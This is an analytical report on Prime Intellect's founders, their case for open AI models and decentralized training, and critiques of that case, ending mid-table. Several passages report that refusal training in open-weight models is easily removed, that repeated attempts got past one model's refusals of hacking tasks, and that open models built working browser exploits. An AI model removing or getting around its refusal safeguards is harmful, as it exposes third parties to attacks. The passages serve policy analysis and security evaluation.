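# Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann on open AI: their public talks, interviews and posts

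## Who the two founders are and where they have spoken

Vincent Weisser, the chief executive, and Johannes Hagemann, the chief technology officer, founded Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that rents out computing power for AI, sells tools for training AI models, and publishes its own models. They introduced the company to the public in April 2024. In interviews, at conferences and on the social network X, they have argued that powerful AI is most dangerous when a few companies or governments control it, and that the remedy is models anyone can obtain, run and alter. They also say that computers scattered around the world can train such models together, without one giant data center. This claim also matters for regulation, because many proposals for governing AI assume that training a strong model takes a large concentration of chips, which a government can find and monitor.

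### Terms

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes those numbers, so that anyone can run or modify it. AI Engineer's *Local Models* (2026) recounts a panel with Weisser where Chris Alexiuk of the chipmaker NVIDIA also counted the data, training method and training software as part of openness, since other teams need them to build on the work. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run a model. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips such as NVIDIA's H100.

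*Pre-training* is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Everything after it is called post-training, and the biggest part of that is now *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to favor the better ones. Will Brown, who leads research at Prime Intellect, explained in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that an *RL environment* combines a set of tasks, a harness (the tools and the loop in which the model acts) and a rubric for grading the result. An environment for spreadsheet work might include a question about how much a company spent on travel in March, a tool for searching the sheet, and a check on the answer. The same environment can be used to train a model or to test it, so Brown treats evaluations as one type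 of environment.

The founders use two further terms loosely. *Distributed training* means training one model on many machines at once, here mostly machines in different places. *Decentralized training* is distributed training on machines that belong to different, independent owners. Asked why the time was right in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (Rowe, 2024), Weisser pointed to Gemini, which he said Google had been unable to train on a single centralized cluster. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, a joint interview of February 2025, Hagemann similarly said that the big technology companies are all looking into training across their own data centers. But in both examples a single company owns all the machines. The examples are decent evidence that distance can be overcome, but no evidence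 that strangers can pool their computers, as a collectively owned model would require.

### Two backgrounds

Weisser came to AI from cryptocurrency and research funding. According to AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser*, he studied at CODE University of Applied Sciences, co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange dex.blue, and then worked in decentralized science, a movement to fund research outside universities and government agencies, often with crypto tools. He led AI and ecosystem work at Molecule, a company in that field, and helped to start VitaDAO, a decentralized autonomous organization that funds longevity research and whose token holders vote on how to use a shared treasury. Gabriele (2026), who interviewed Weisser for his podcast The Generalist, credits him with helping to unlock roughly $40 million for unconventional research. Weisser also helped to organize Zuzalu, a two-month gathering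 of technologists and scientists in Montenegro in 2023. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, initiated the gathering.

This history makes much of what Weisser later proposed easier to understand. His scheme for AI models resembles a DAO in which members contribute computing power and code as well as money. The complaint behind it is also one a research funder would make. He told Rowe that academics lack computing power while Silicon Valley's big companies work behind closed doors, and that there was "no middle ground."

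He has said that he has found the standard forecasts of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work) plausible since reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He borrows his comparison of regulating compute to regulating mathematics from the physicist David Deutsch. The company takes its name from Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, in which a single machine gains power over everything, an outcome much like the one the founders fear.

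Hagemann is an engineer who builds training systems. Before Prime Intellect he worked at Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, where he "built large-scale LLM training frameworks", according to the investor Radical Ventures. In public he talks mostly about related technical questions, such as how to split a model across machines, how often the machines must exchange results, and how much memory a contributor's chip needs. Both founders are from Europe but moved away. In a conversation that included Hagemann, Weisser gave overregulation as one of the reasons for leaving and called Europe's AI community dead. Hagemann added no reasons of his own.

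### What the company sells and builds

Prime Intellect began as a market for compute. Weisser told Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, that a startup once had to sign a two-year contract to get a thousand GPUs. Prime Intellect collected offers from data centers, cloud companies, startups with spare chips and billionaires who had bought tens of thousands of H100s, and it let customers search them in one place. It did not buy chips on a large scale itself. Weisser compared the company to Airbnb and said, "We're not a hotel." By February 2025 a customer could rent a thousand H100s on demand, and Labenz found the newer H200 on the site for $1.49 an hour.

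The market still exists, but the company now sells a full set of tools for adapting models. AI Engineer's profile of the company describes a platform called Lab, where customers turn their tasks into RL environments, train a model in them, test it and deploy it. The company also rents out sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a model can run code without damaging other systems. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) notes that developers often customize an existing open model rather than train one from scratch, and the platform serves these developers. One customer, the financial software company Ramp, used Lab to train a small model that finds answers in spreadsheets.

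In *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, from July 2026, Prime Intellect reported over 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. Radical Ventures led the round, which valued the company at $1 billion and included the investment arms of NVIDIA, Intel and Dell. Two years earlier, the company had raised $5.5 million in a round led by the crypto investors Distributed Global and CoinFund. Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, from October 2026, classed it among the neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI.

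Prime Intellect also publishes a series of open models called INTELLECT, the third of which came out in late 2025. In August 2026 it released a coding agent, Prime Agent. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) report in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* that it had been downloaded more than 300,000 times by October. They also describe a two-week project in which Prime Agent directed over 2,000 agents to rewrite its own code in the programming language Rust. The agents worked in more than 10,000 of the company's sandboxes and used over 200 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that the company hosts.

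### The four-part plan

The founders published a four-point "masterplan" on the day of the launch. Labenz went through it again in introducing the episode of February 2025, and set beside each part what the company had to show for it:

1. An international market for compute, which was running.
2. Software for distributed training. In November 2024 the company had used its software to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents.
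3. Scientific models with high impact. Labenz's example was METAGENE-1, which the company had developed with the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a pandemic-detection project, and others. He described it as useful for spotting outbreaks and, by its architecture, incapable of generating new pathogens.
4. A protocol for collective ownership: a shared network in which people who contribute compute, code or money would co-own the resulting models. This part, Labenz noted, still lay ahead.

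In the interview, Weisser describes the parts as depending on one another. If a training run can move between sites, it can go wherever chips are idle and cheap, which lowers its cost. The owners of idle chips earn something by lending them to a shared model. Companies that host open models compete mainly on the price of compute, so a more efficient compute market should make the models cheaper to use. This reasoning is behind the slogan about making intelligence "too cheap to meter".

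Weisser's version differs from Labenz's at the third step, where Weisser spoke of leading open models in general, to which anyone could contribute spare compute. He mentioned the continuous improvement of R1, the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but did not mention science. In its launch post, Prime Intellect (2024) had listed science as one of four fields, after language, agents and code. "Scientific models" is therefore a narrow label for what the founders had in mind, and METAGENE-1 is better read as one example of the third step than as its purpose.

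Labenz asked what kind of company it was. Weisser answered that it was a Delaware C corporation, the usual legal form for an American startup, but with a setup "more akin to Ethereum". He said the company was creating a foundation to support the technology and give grants to people developing it in the open, and that anyone would be free to copy and change the system. Over time, he said, it could become something like a public utility owned by its users. He did not explain in that answer how a corporation with shareholders would hand over a valuable network to its users, or what say the foundation would have over the corporation.

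### The public statements

Weisser speaks to very different audiences, and his emphasis varies with them. On 6 May 2025 he was the guest on The Index's *Building & Training Open AI Intelligence* (2025), a podcast on the website of the cryptocurrency network Solana. The talk covered crypto-economic rewards for contributors, and its last chapter is titled "Open Intelligence on Crypto Rails". A week later he appeared on TBPN, a live show about the technology business. According to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), he said that the company's cheap method of checking contributors' work made its network affordable for AI researchers and not merely interesting to blockchain projects. A week is too short for a change of strategy, so the difference probably reflects the audiences, and a contrast between any two of his talks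 is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

He was back on TBPN in December, as TBPN Digest's summary of the INTELLECT-3 interview (2025) records, and again in July 2026, in the episode *Ben Thompson Joins, 5.6 Sol Reactions, Coatue Bets Big on Blue Origin* (2026). Two recorded talks at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes ambitious technology, concern science more than AI infrastructure; Foresight Institute's *Vincent Weisser* lists both, and the earlier one predates the company's launch. (AGI, in the title of the later one, is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.)

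| Date | Speaker | Venue | Audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Weisser | Foresight Institute, Vision Weekend USA | Technologists and scientists | "Why Decentralize Science?" |
| 22 April 2024 | Both | Launch post, Prime Intellect | Prospective users, contributors and recruits | The company and its four-point plan |
| 23 April 2024 | Weisser | Fortune, interview with Rowe | Business readers | First funding round; compute for researchers |
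| 5 February 2025 | Both | The Cognitive Revolution | People who follow AI closely | The plan, AI policy, distributed training |
| 2025 | Weisser | Foresight Institute, AI x Bio Workshop | Researchers in AI and biology | "Can AGI Solve Science?" |
| 6 May 2025 | Weisser | The Index, with Alex Kehaya | Crypto developers and investors | Shared ownership, rewards for contributors |
| 13 May 2025 | Weisser | TBPN; summary in TBPN Digest | Technology industry | INTELLECT-2 |
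| 1 December 2025 | Weisser | TBPN; summary in TBPN Digest | Technology industry | INTELLECT-3; models for single companies |
| 10 February 2026 | Hagemann, with Will Brown | Training Data, podcast of Sequoia Capital | Startup founders and investors | RL environments, post-training |
| 24 March 2026 | Weisser | The Generalist, with Gabriele | Readers interested in technology and business | One superintelligence against many |
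| Mid-2026 | Weisser | AI Engineer World's Fair, panel | Software engineers | Open models that companies own and adapt |
| 8 July 2026 | Weisser | TBPN, *Ben Thompson Joins, 5.6 Sol Reactions, Coatue Bets Big on Blue Origin* | Technology industry | The $130 million round |

Hagemann appears in three of these twelve entries and Weisser in eleven. Even in their joint interview, Weisser answered most of the questions about society and nearly all the questions about regulation. When Hagemann first spoke, he said that the two were "pretty much aligned" and that a single superintelligence would be the most dangerous outcome. The political claims therefore come mainly from Weisser, and Hagemann is on record agreeing with them only in general terms. Hagemann is the main source on the mechanics of distributed training.

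The published wording is also not always reliable. The Cognitive Revolution's transcript is machine-made and has "superintendent" in Hagemann's remark about a single superintelligence. Sequoia Capital's transcript and TBPN Digest both write "RCI" for Arcee AI, a model developer that works closely with Prime Intellect. TBPN Digest offers summaries, so its phrases are not necessarily Weisser's. Both founders also post on X, but outsiders can no longer retrieve many of those posts, and a view missing from the talks may well have appeared there.

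## Their case against concentrated AI and for open models

The founders have made their political argument in pieces, most fully in the joint interview of February 2025. Put in order, it runs:

1. Superintelligence will probably arrive within about a decade.
2. The worst outcome is that a few states and companies control it.
3. People can defend themselves against such AI only if they have comparable AI of their own.
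4. So everyone should have access to strong models, and to the compute for running and improving them.

Other people who worry about AI accept much of this. They disagree with Weisser and Hagemann mostly about defense, because giving everyone comparable AI also gives it to attackers.

### Why they fear concentration more than loss of control

Weisser expected progress to be uneven. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people will wait for very reliable systems before they hand over important work, because an investment agent that fails 1% of the time could lose all its owner's money. He also thought that curing diseases would take longer than automating programming, because biology is harder to simulate. These reservations barely weaken the rest of the argument, which depends only on such AI arriving and giving its owners great power.

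He said that large states and corporations already resemble superintelligences with many agents inside them, steered by democracy or by shareholders. He feared that they alone would own artificial superintelligence, "completely disenfranchising large parts of humanity," but did not explain how that would happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave one explanation in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that whoever controls all the AIs will not need humans. Ordinary people now have some of their power because governments and employers depend on them and they can refuse to work or fight. Kokotajlo also said that if a few companies each run a million copies of their best models, the values of about ten minds will direct almost everything. He added that nobody can yet choose those values, because alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its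 developers intend) remains unsolved.

Weisser went further in his March 2026 conversation with Gabriele, arguing that an AI perfectly aligned with a small group is itself a danger and that many superintelligences are safer than one. The first claim is probably the strongest part of his case. A company could solve alignment and still leave everyone else at its mercy, so technical safety research alone cannot remove the danger. The second claim needs more support, because many superintelligences are safer only if they restrain one another and none can do irreparable harm before the others respond. If Kokotajlo is right about alignment, wide distribution would also mean more owners with systems they can't control.

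Labenz raised a version of this problem in 2025. He liked the idea of many actors checking one another, and compared concentrated AI to a drug that is harmless in the leaf but dangerous once purified. But he struggled to picture a stable equilibrium and asked Weisser to describe one. Weisser described a daily life in which people would live as if they were financially independent, pay extra for human company, and direct large numbers of AI workers, but he did not explain what would keep the balance of power stable.

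Labenz then asked Weisser whether he had a "p(doom)", an estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Weisser thought the concept did more harm than good. He said that people who give a figure such as 20% can often justify it only by citing someone else who gives the same figure, and that they then base policy on it. This is a fair complaint about false precision, but in the same answer he said that over shorter time frames the probabilities favor good outcomes, which is also an estimate, though without a number. Labenz puts his own p(doom) at anywhere from 5% to 95%, meaning that nobody has given him a good enough reason either to stop worrying or to give up.

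When Labenz asked whether it was a mistake to worry about AI getting out of control, Weisser compared AI to the industrial revolution and the internet, which caused upheaval but, in his view, did far more good than harm. He added that a single world government, set up to prevent extinction, would probably be a bigger risk than the "sci-fi scenarios". This is an objection to one remedy, and it gives no reason to think that humans would keep control of AI.

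### Does equal access favor the defender?

Weisser said that "you and I" cannot defend ourselves against an AGI without having one, and gave cyberattacks and biological threats as examples. He was drawing on defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's proposal to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones.

Cybersecurity is the best place to test the claim, since open models are now good enough to help both attackers and defenders. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's running list of its findings, includes a report of 29 October 2026 on the period between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users. The open model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Equal access favors the attacker during that period, because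 one working exploit is enough for an attack, while having an AI of their own does little to help users, who have to wait for the update. Attackers have begun to use such tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which researchers at Dream found open-source AI agents.

Equal access does help some defenders. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, an organization can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. An open model is also cheap. A long simulated attack that cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both a small hospital testing its own network and a criminal can afford that.

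The claim is even weaker in biology. A household with an excellent model cannot make itself immune to a new pathogen. It needs vaccines, filters and early warning, and public institutions or large companies supply most of those. Weisser seemed to accept this when he said early detection and vaccines would keep the next pandemic from becoming a disaster, but those defenses do not require everybody to own the strongest model.

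### Inspection, repair and recall

Weisser's other main argument for open models is that outsiders can examine them. He said that if AI is to handle his healthcare and his children's education, he wants people to be able to look inside it and run their own tests. He argued that openness makes the software underlying the internet and blockchains safer, because many people try to break it and others fix the flaws they find. He concluded that everyone would be much safer if all frontier models were completely open. In his view, closed models should face stricter rules than open ones, and outside experts should get far deeper access to them than the usual interface allows.

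Labenz agreed that safety researchers need more access but made three objections. The first was that publishing a model's weights does not make it transparent. He had invested in Goodfire, a company that tries to work out what happens inside models, and he thought the field was nowhere near able to certify that an open model such as Meta's Llama was under control. The comparison with open software is weak here because nobody can yet read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Still, AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, is impossible without the weights.

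Repair is a bigger problem for the analogy. People at risk from a flaw in a web server can install the programmer's fix, but when the danger is that somebody will use a model to attack others, the attacker is the one who would have to install the safer version, and can simply keep the old one. AISI found that anyone who has a model's weights can often easily undo its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past that. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. So Weisser's argument works for a hospital that wants a dependable model, but much less well for the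 hospital's neighbors if they fear what someone else will do with the same model. The problem of repair also matters for his proposal on regulation, because closed developers, though they reveal less, can monitor use, ban customers and withdraw a model, and nobody can do that for a downloaded copy.

Labenz's second objection was that released weights cannot be recalled. His third was that later training can give an old model abilities its makers did not foresee. His example was DeepSeek, which had taken mid-sized open models and improved their reasoning more than he suspected their original developers would have predicted. A model might therefore look harmless at release and become dangerous a year later, when nobody could take it back.

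Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training," according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, under a license that lets anyone modify them. A safety test of GLM-5.2 in June would have missed what more training could get out of the same base by August. Z.ai has skills and computers that most attackers lack, but Prime Intellect's business is to make this kind of training easier. According to AI Engineer, Weisser argues that open weights mean little while a handful of companies control the infrastructure for improving them. If he succeeds in spreading that infrastructure, more people will be able to do what Z.ai did, for either good or harmful purposes.

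Neither founder answered these objections when Labenz made them, because Labenz immediately moved on to ask about METAGENE-1. Weisser had said earlier that most people use technology lawfully and that policy should focus on the tiny minority who misuse it. That answer is adequate for cars, but much less so for a tool that one person could use to harm thousands. He could have made the better reply that concentrated power may be just as hard to reverse as a model release.

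The importance of the recall problem depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones in dangerous skills. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. In July AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These groups measured different things, so the difference between AISI's estimate and Epoch AI's later one does not show that the gap is widening.

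A single benchmark can hide the gap between open and closed models. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which also tests whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into attacks, GLM-5.3 trailed both. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had similarly found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

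AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have several months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This is nearly the opposite of Weisser's theory, because it relies on defenders getting strong AI before everyone else does. Even Z.ai acted on a similar idea in August, when it gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled settings, according to Axios. By October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 among open models.

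Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, comes closer to Weisser's conclusion. He agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that nobody can now reserve powerful hacking AI for benign users, so organizations must prepare for attackers who have it. But the open releases are a large part of why nobody can restrict it. He makes a good argument for equipping defenders now, though it has little bearing on whether the next, more dangerous model should be open.

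### METAGENE-1, the favorable case

The founders' best example of openness that favors defense is METAGENE-1, which screens sewage for signs of pandemics. Grimm explains the underlying method, metagenomic sequencing, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*. A laboratory breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments and reads them. Scientists can then identify known pathogens and look more closely at fragments that match nothing. They do not need to know in advance what they are looking for, as they would with a test for one virus.

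*METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights, trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs (the "letters" of genetic code) from American wastewater. The University of Southern California led the research (the interview transcript has "UCL"), the Nucleic Acid Observatory supplied the data, and Prime Intellect provided the computers. Hagemann is one of the seven authors. The model learns to predict the next piece of a genetic sequence. A fragment that is very hard to predict is unlike the usual contents of sewage and may deserve attention.

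In tests on genetic fragments, some of them from human-infecting viruses, METAGENE-1 scored 93.0 on average, where 100 is perfect; the best rival model scored 87.9. Liu and colleagues also tried it as an anomaly detector, and it separated wastewater sequences from human, mouse and random ones fairly reliably. This test was easy because the wastewater sequences came from the model's own training data, and telling sewage from mouse DNA is much easier than noticing a new virus in sewage.

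Weisser used the model to show how little compute a valuable project can need. The transcript gives the cost as "$2,030,000", which cannot be right; he almost certainly said "twenty, thirty thousand dollars." The paper has no dollar figure, but the cost can be estimated from its other details. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 7 billion weights and 370 billion tokens require about 1.6 × 10²² operations. The team used 32 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, which makes about 11,000 GPU-hours, or two weeks. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, that is $22,000 to $33,000. Weisser was wrong that wastewater gave the first sign of COVID; doctors in Wuhan found it in their patients.

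The safety case rests mainly on the model's narrow abilities. It can handle only 512 tokens at once, or about 2,300 base pairs at the average token length in its training data, whereas a coronavirus genome has about 30,000. The wastewater fragments it learned from were 100 to 300 base pairs long. It also can't take instructions in ordinary language. Labenz had ruled out its generating new pathogens. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the short context limits its use for designing sequences and that releasing it poses "minimal risk."

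That is a good argument for releasing METAGENE-1, but it does not carry over to general models. People want a general model because it can follow instructions, work through long problems and apply what it knows to new tasks, so its developer cannot make it safe by removing those abilities. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that larger genomic models could help someone design dangerous sequences, and they call for rigorous safety assessments before anyone decides to publish one. Prime Intellect's announcement, *METAGENE-1* (2025), repeats the warning. Larger models of this type now exist. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* describes a family called EDEN with up to 28 billion weights. Hagemann thus put his name to a rule of testing first and publishing only if the results allow it. A month later, Weisser said that all frontier models should be completely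 open. Neither reconciles the two positions in the interview's discussion of biology, where they conflict most clearly.

Labenz asked which other projects would favor defense by design, and doubted that a general AI scientist would. Weisser suggested a model of a living cell and an autonomous AI scientist with guardrails and human oversight. But if the AI scientist's weights are open, a user can remove the guardrails and run it without oversight.

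### Laws, hearsay and the control of compute

Weisser's general objection to AI regulation is that well-meaning developers obey it and bad actors do not. The same is true of most laws, and frontier developers are large, visible companies that would find it hard to ignore one. He said the EU AI Act had improved nothing and had made life harder for small companies, but the interview came out three days after the Act's first prohibitions took effect and six months before its duties for general-purpose models did. He also cited California's SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill that had no results to judge because the governor had vetoed it in September 2024.

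Labenz defended the final version of SB 1047. He had disliked an earlier draft because it gave too much power to an appointed panel. As he understood the final text, a frontier developer had to write a safety plan, publish it and accept some scrutiny, which he considered a light burden. He asked what Weisser would expect of a responsible developer instead. Weisser called the labs' existing practices, such as trying to provoke bad behavior from a model before release, very reasonable. He put part of the responsibility on users, but did not say what was wrong with requiring a published plan.

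Some of his strongest claims are hearsay. He said that some of the biggest funders of AI policy work regretted their donations, that key policy people at the leading labs had changed their minds, and that he knew worrying stories about almost all of those labs. He may well have heard all of this, but he didn't name the people or tell the stories, so listeners can't check his claims or tell how common such regrets are.

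Weisser claimed that compute governance makes "zero sense." He argued that if one country restricts computing power, the chips will move to places with fewer rules, as Bitcoin mining moved when China banned it. And if developers can train a model across many sites, a regulator can't simply watch one building. He said that "Jay Clark", presumably Jack Clark of Anthropic, had commented on Prime Intellect's work and told supporters of compute governance to update their views. Labenz quoted Clark's own words about a possible "world of models trained continuously in the invisible global compute sea." Clark's words describe a serious difficulty for regulators, but they fall well short of supporting Weisser's claim.

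One argument for keeping compute governance is that few companies can make advanced chips, so a government can track their sale, restrict their export, or require cloud companies to identify large customers, wherever the training takes place. Hagemann supported this argument himself when Labenz asked whether a home computer could usefully join a training run. He said the work needed high-end GPUs, in practice whole machines of A100s or H100s, because of the memory involved. Those are expensive and mostly sit in data centers. Prime Intellect's marketplace, which rents out a thousand at a time, would be an obvious place to check who is renting them. Weisser's Bitcoin comparison also proves less than he wanted, because it shows that a ban in one country moves an industry elsewhere, which is a reason for countries to coordinate.

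The case against decentralized training is that most rules have to be applied to a particular person or company. In *Decentralizing AI*, a May 2025 podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, the lawyer Anna Gressel asked how the US AI Diffusion Rule could apply to a truly decentralized run that produced a frontier model. The rule required a license to move advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, between countries. In a decentralized run, the chips stay where they are, each contributor may hold too few to attract attention, and there may be no single developer to license. The US government announced that month that it would scrap the rule, but her question also applies to any reporting threshold set for one company or one site. She also noted that decentralized models were still far from the frontier. Export controls can still limit how many chips reach a country, even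 if regulators can't track what the owners do with them. Whether that is enough depends on how strong a model many small contributors can train together.

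## Their claim that scattered computers can train frontier models, and by when

Hagemann made the technical case in the second half of the February 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The machines in a training run ordinarily exchange far more data than internet connections can carry, and his solution was to reduce how much they exchange.

### Why training needs fast links, and how DiLoCo avoids them

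The simplest way to spread training over many machines is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a full copy of the model. Each machine processes different text and computes a *gradient*, a list with one proposed adjustment for every weight. The machines average their gradients, apply the result to all the copies, and begin the next step. As Labenz pointed out, a gradient is as large as the model. For a model with 10 billion weights, at 32 bits (four bytes) per number, the gradient to exchange at every step is 40 GB.

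Links inside a data center can carry up to 3.2 terabits per second. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports speeds of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second between sites. Sending 40 GB at those speeds takes between 80 seconds and 11 minutes, while the calculations for one step took about 23 seconds, so the GPUs would have been idle most of the time.

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, replaces the exchange at every step with an occasional one:

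1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps (100 in INTELLECT-1).
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference is called a *pseudo-gradient*, because it captures the change over all those steps and not the gradient of any single one.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients and use the result to update the shared model, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. The next round starts from there.

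Prime Intellect also rounded each number in the pseudo-gradient to 8 bits, which cut each exchange from 40 GB to 10 GB. With one exchange every 100 steps, the average is 0.1 GB per step, 400 times less than in ordinary training.

Nobody has proved that DiLoCo should work as well as averaging at every step. Hagemann called its performance an empirical result. Google DeepMind had shown it for a model with 400 million weights, and Prime Intellect repeated it with one billion before trying ten billion. Hagemann said DiLoCo learns a little more slowly at first, when the sites' changes point in much the same direction and averaging them adds little, but later almost catches up.

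### What INTELLECT-1 showed

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens over six weeks in October and November 2024. Thirty contributors supplied the machines, which were servers with eight H100s each. Up to 14 servers ran at once, in up to eight data centers on three continents. The training was decentralized but did not use home computers.

The method did reduce communication. After every 38 minutes of calculation, a typical exchange took 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread around the world. The GPUs were therefore calculating 96% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second. Jaghouar and colleagues say that communication took 2–10% of training time, which does not match their global figures. Training usually continued when a machine dropped out, but when four of twelve dropped out together, the team restarted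 from a saved copy.

It is harder to say how much the method reduced the model's quality. Hagemann admitted that Prime Intellect had no baseline, meaning an identical model trained in one place, because a small startup could not afford a second run. Without one, comparisons with other models cannot isolate the effect of DiLoCo. Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with older models, of which the closest match is Meta's LLaMA-7B, released in February 2023 and trained on the same number of tokens. INTELLECT-1 beat it on five of eight benchmarks, including the broad knowledge test MMLU (37.5% against 35.1%), and lost on three, which is not impressive for a model with more weights and newer data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) compares it more favorably, finding it about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained at around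 the same time with a similar amount of compute.

### The limits Hagemann admitted

The first was the number of workers, meaning the sites that train separately between exchanges. Hagemann said that DiLoCo had worked well with about 16, but that a truly decentralized run would need hundreds or thousands, and with that many the useful signal begins to get lost in the averaging. Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase does the same harm, a run with 10,000 workers would need about six times the compute of a centralized one. That would be expensive but not unreasonable if the scattered chips were cheap enough.

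Memory is a stricter limit. Hagemann explained that a machine in training stores each weight and its gradient at 16 bits, plus four numbers at 32 bits: more precise copies of both, and two running averages that steady the updates. This takes 20 bytes per weight, or 200 GB for a model the size of INTELLECT-1, not counting the memory needed to process text. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion weights, would need more than 13 TB, the memory of about 21 such servers. Hagemann thought that moving some of these numbers to a server's ordinary memory could let one server train a model of around 100 billion weights, but not R1.

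There are two ways around the memory problem. A whole cluster can act as one worker, but that shuts out anyone who doesn't have a cluster. Or the machines can divide the model's layers among themselves and pass intermediate results along a chain. Hagemann was "a bit bearish" on the second approach because the intermediate results grow with the length of the text, and reasoning models work with very long texts. He may have been too pessimistic. According to Epoch AI, by the end of 2025 the startup Pluralis Research had compressed those results up to a hundredfold and trained a model this way, though it was still a small one, with 8 billion weights.

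### Reinforcement learning and INTELLECT-2

Both founders expected reinforcement learning to make training on scattered computers easier. Weisser called the approach behind R1 "perfect for a decentralized setting." In pre-training, the model's weights change after every passage it reads, whereas in reinforcement learning they change only after it has written many long attempts. Hagemann estimated that each update would take minutes of writing, perhaps hours. Labenz added that difficult tasks require even more writing per update, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs a thousand tries to learn anything.

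A machine that only generates attempts has no gradients to store or exchange, so it needs much less memory than one that trains the model. It still needs a fresh copy of the weights now and then.

Prime Intellect put this into practice within three months. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, and trained it further for two weeks on mathematics and programming problems. Outside contributors' machines downloaded the current model and generated answers, 4,096 per round. A central cluster that Prime Intellect trusted then updated the weights and sent them out through relay servers. Each 62 GB transfer took 14 minutes on average, but contributors did not have to wait for it because they could keep working with a version two steps old. In a preliminary test on a much smaller model, delays of up to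 four steps had done no harm.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the company had to guard against cheating. A contributor might run a smaller model and pass off its output as the real one's. The defense, TOPLOC, requires each machine to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state at regular intervals in the text. A validator runs the finished text through the genuine model and compares fingerprints. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model can process existing words all at once instead of producing them one by one. Validators check only a random sample, and a contributor who fails loses its stake and its place in the run. Other rules stop contributors from choosing easy problems or cutting answers short. Scoring is the weak point, because contributors' machines ran the tests on the model's code themselves, and the checks that Jaghouar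 and colleagues list for the reported scores establish only that they fall within an allowed range.

TOPLOC slowed generation by only about 1%. Jaghouar and colleagues give no dollar cost for the run as a whole. The gains over QwQ-32B were small:

| Benchmark | What it tests | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
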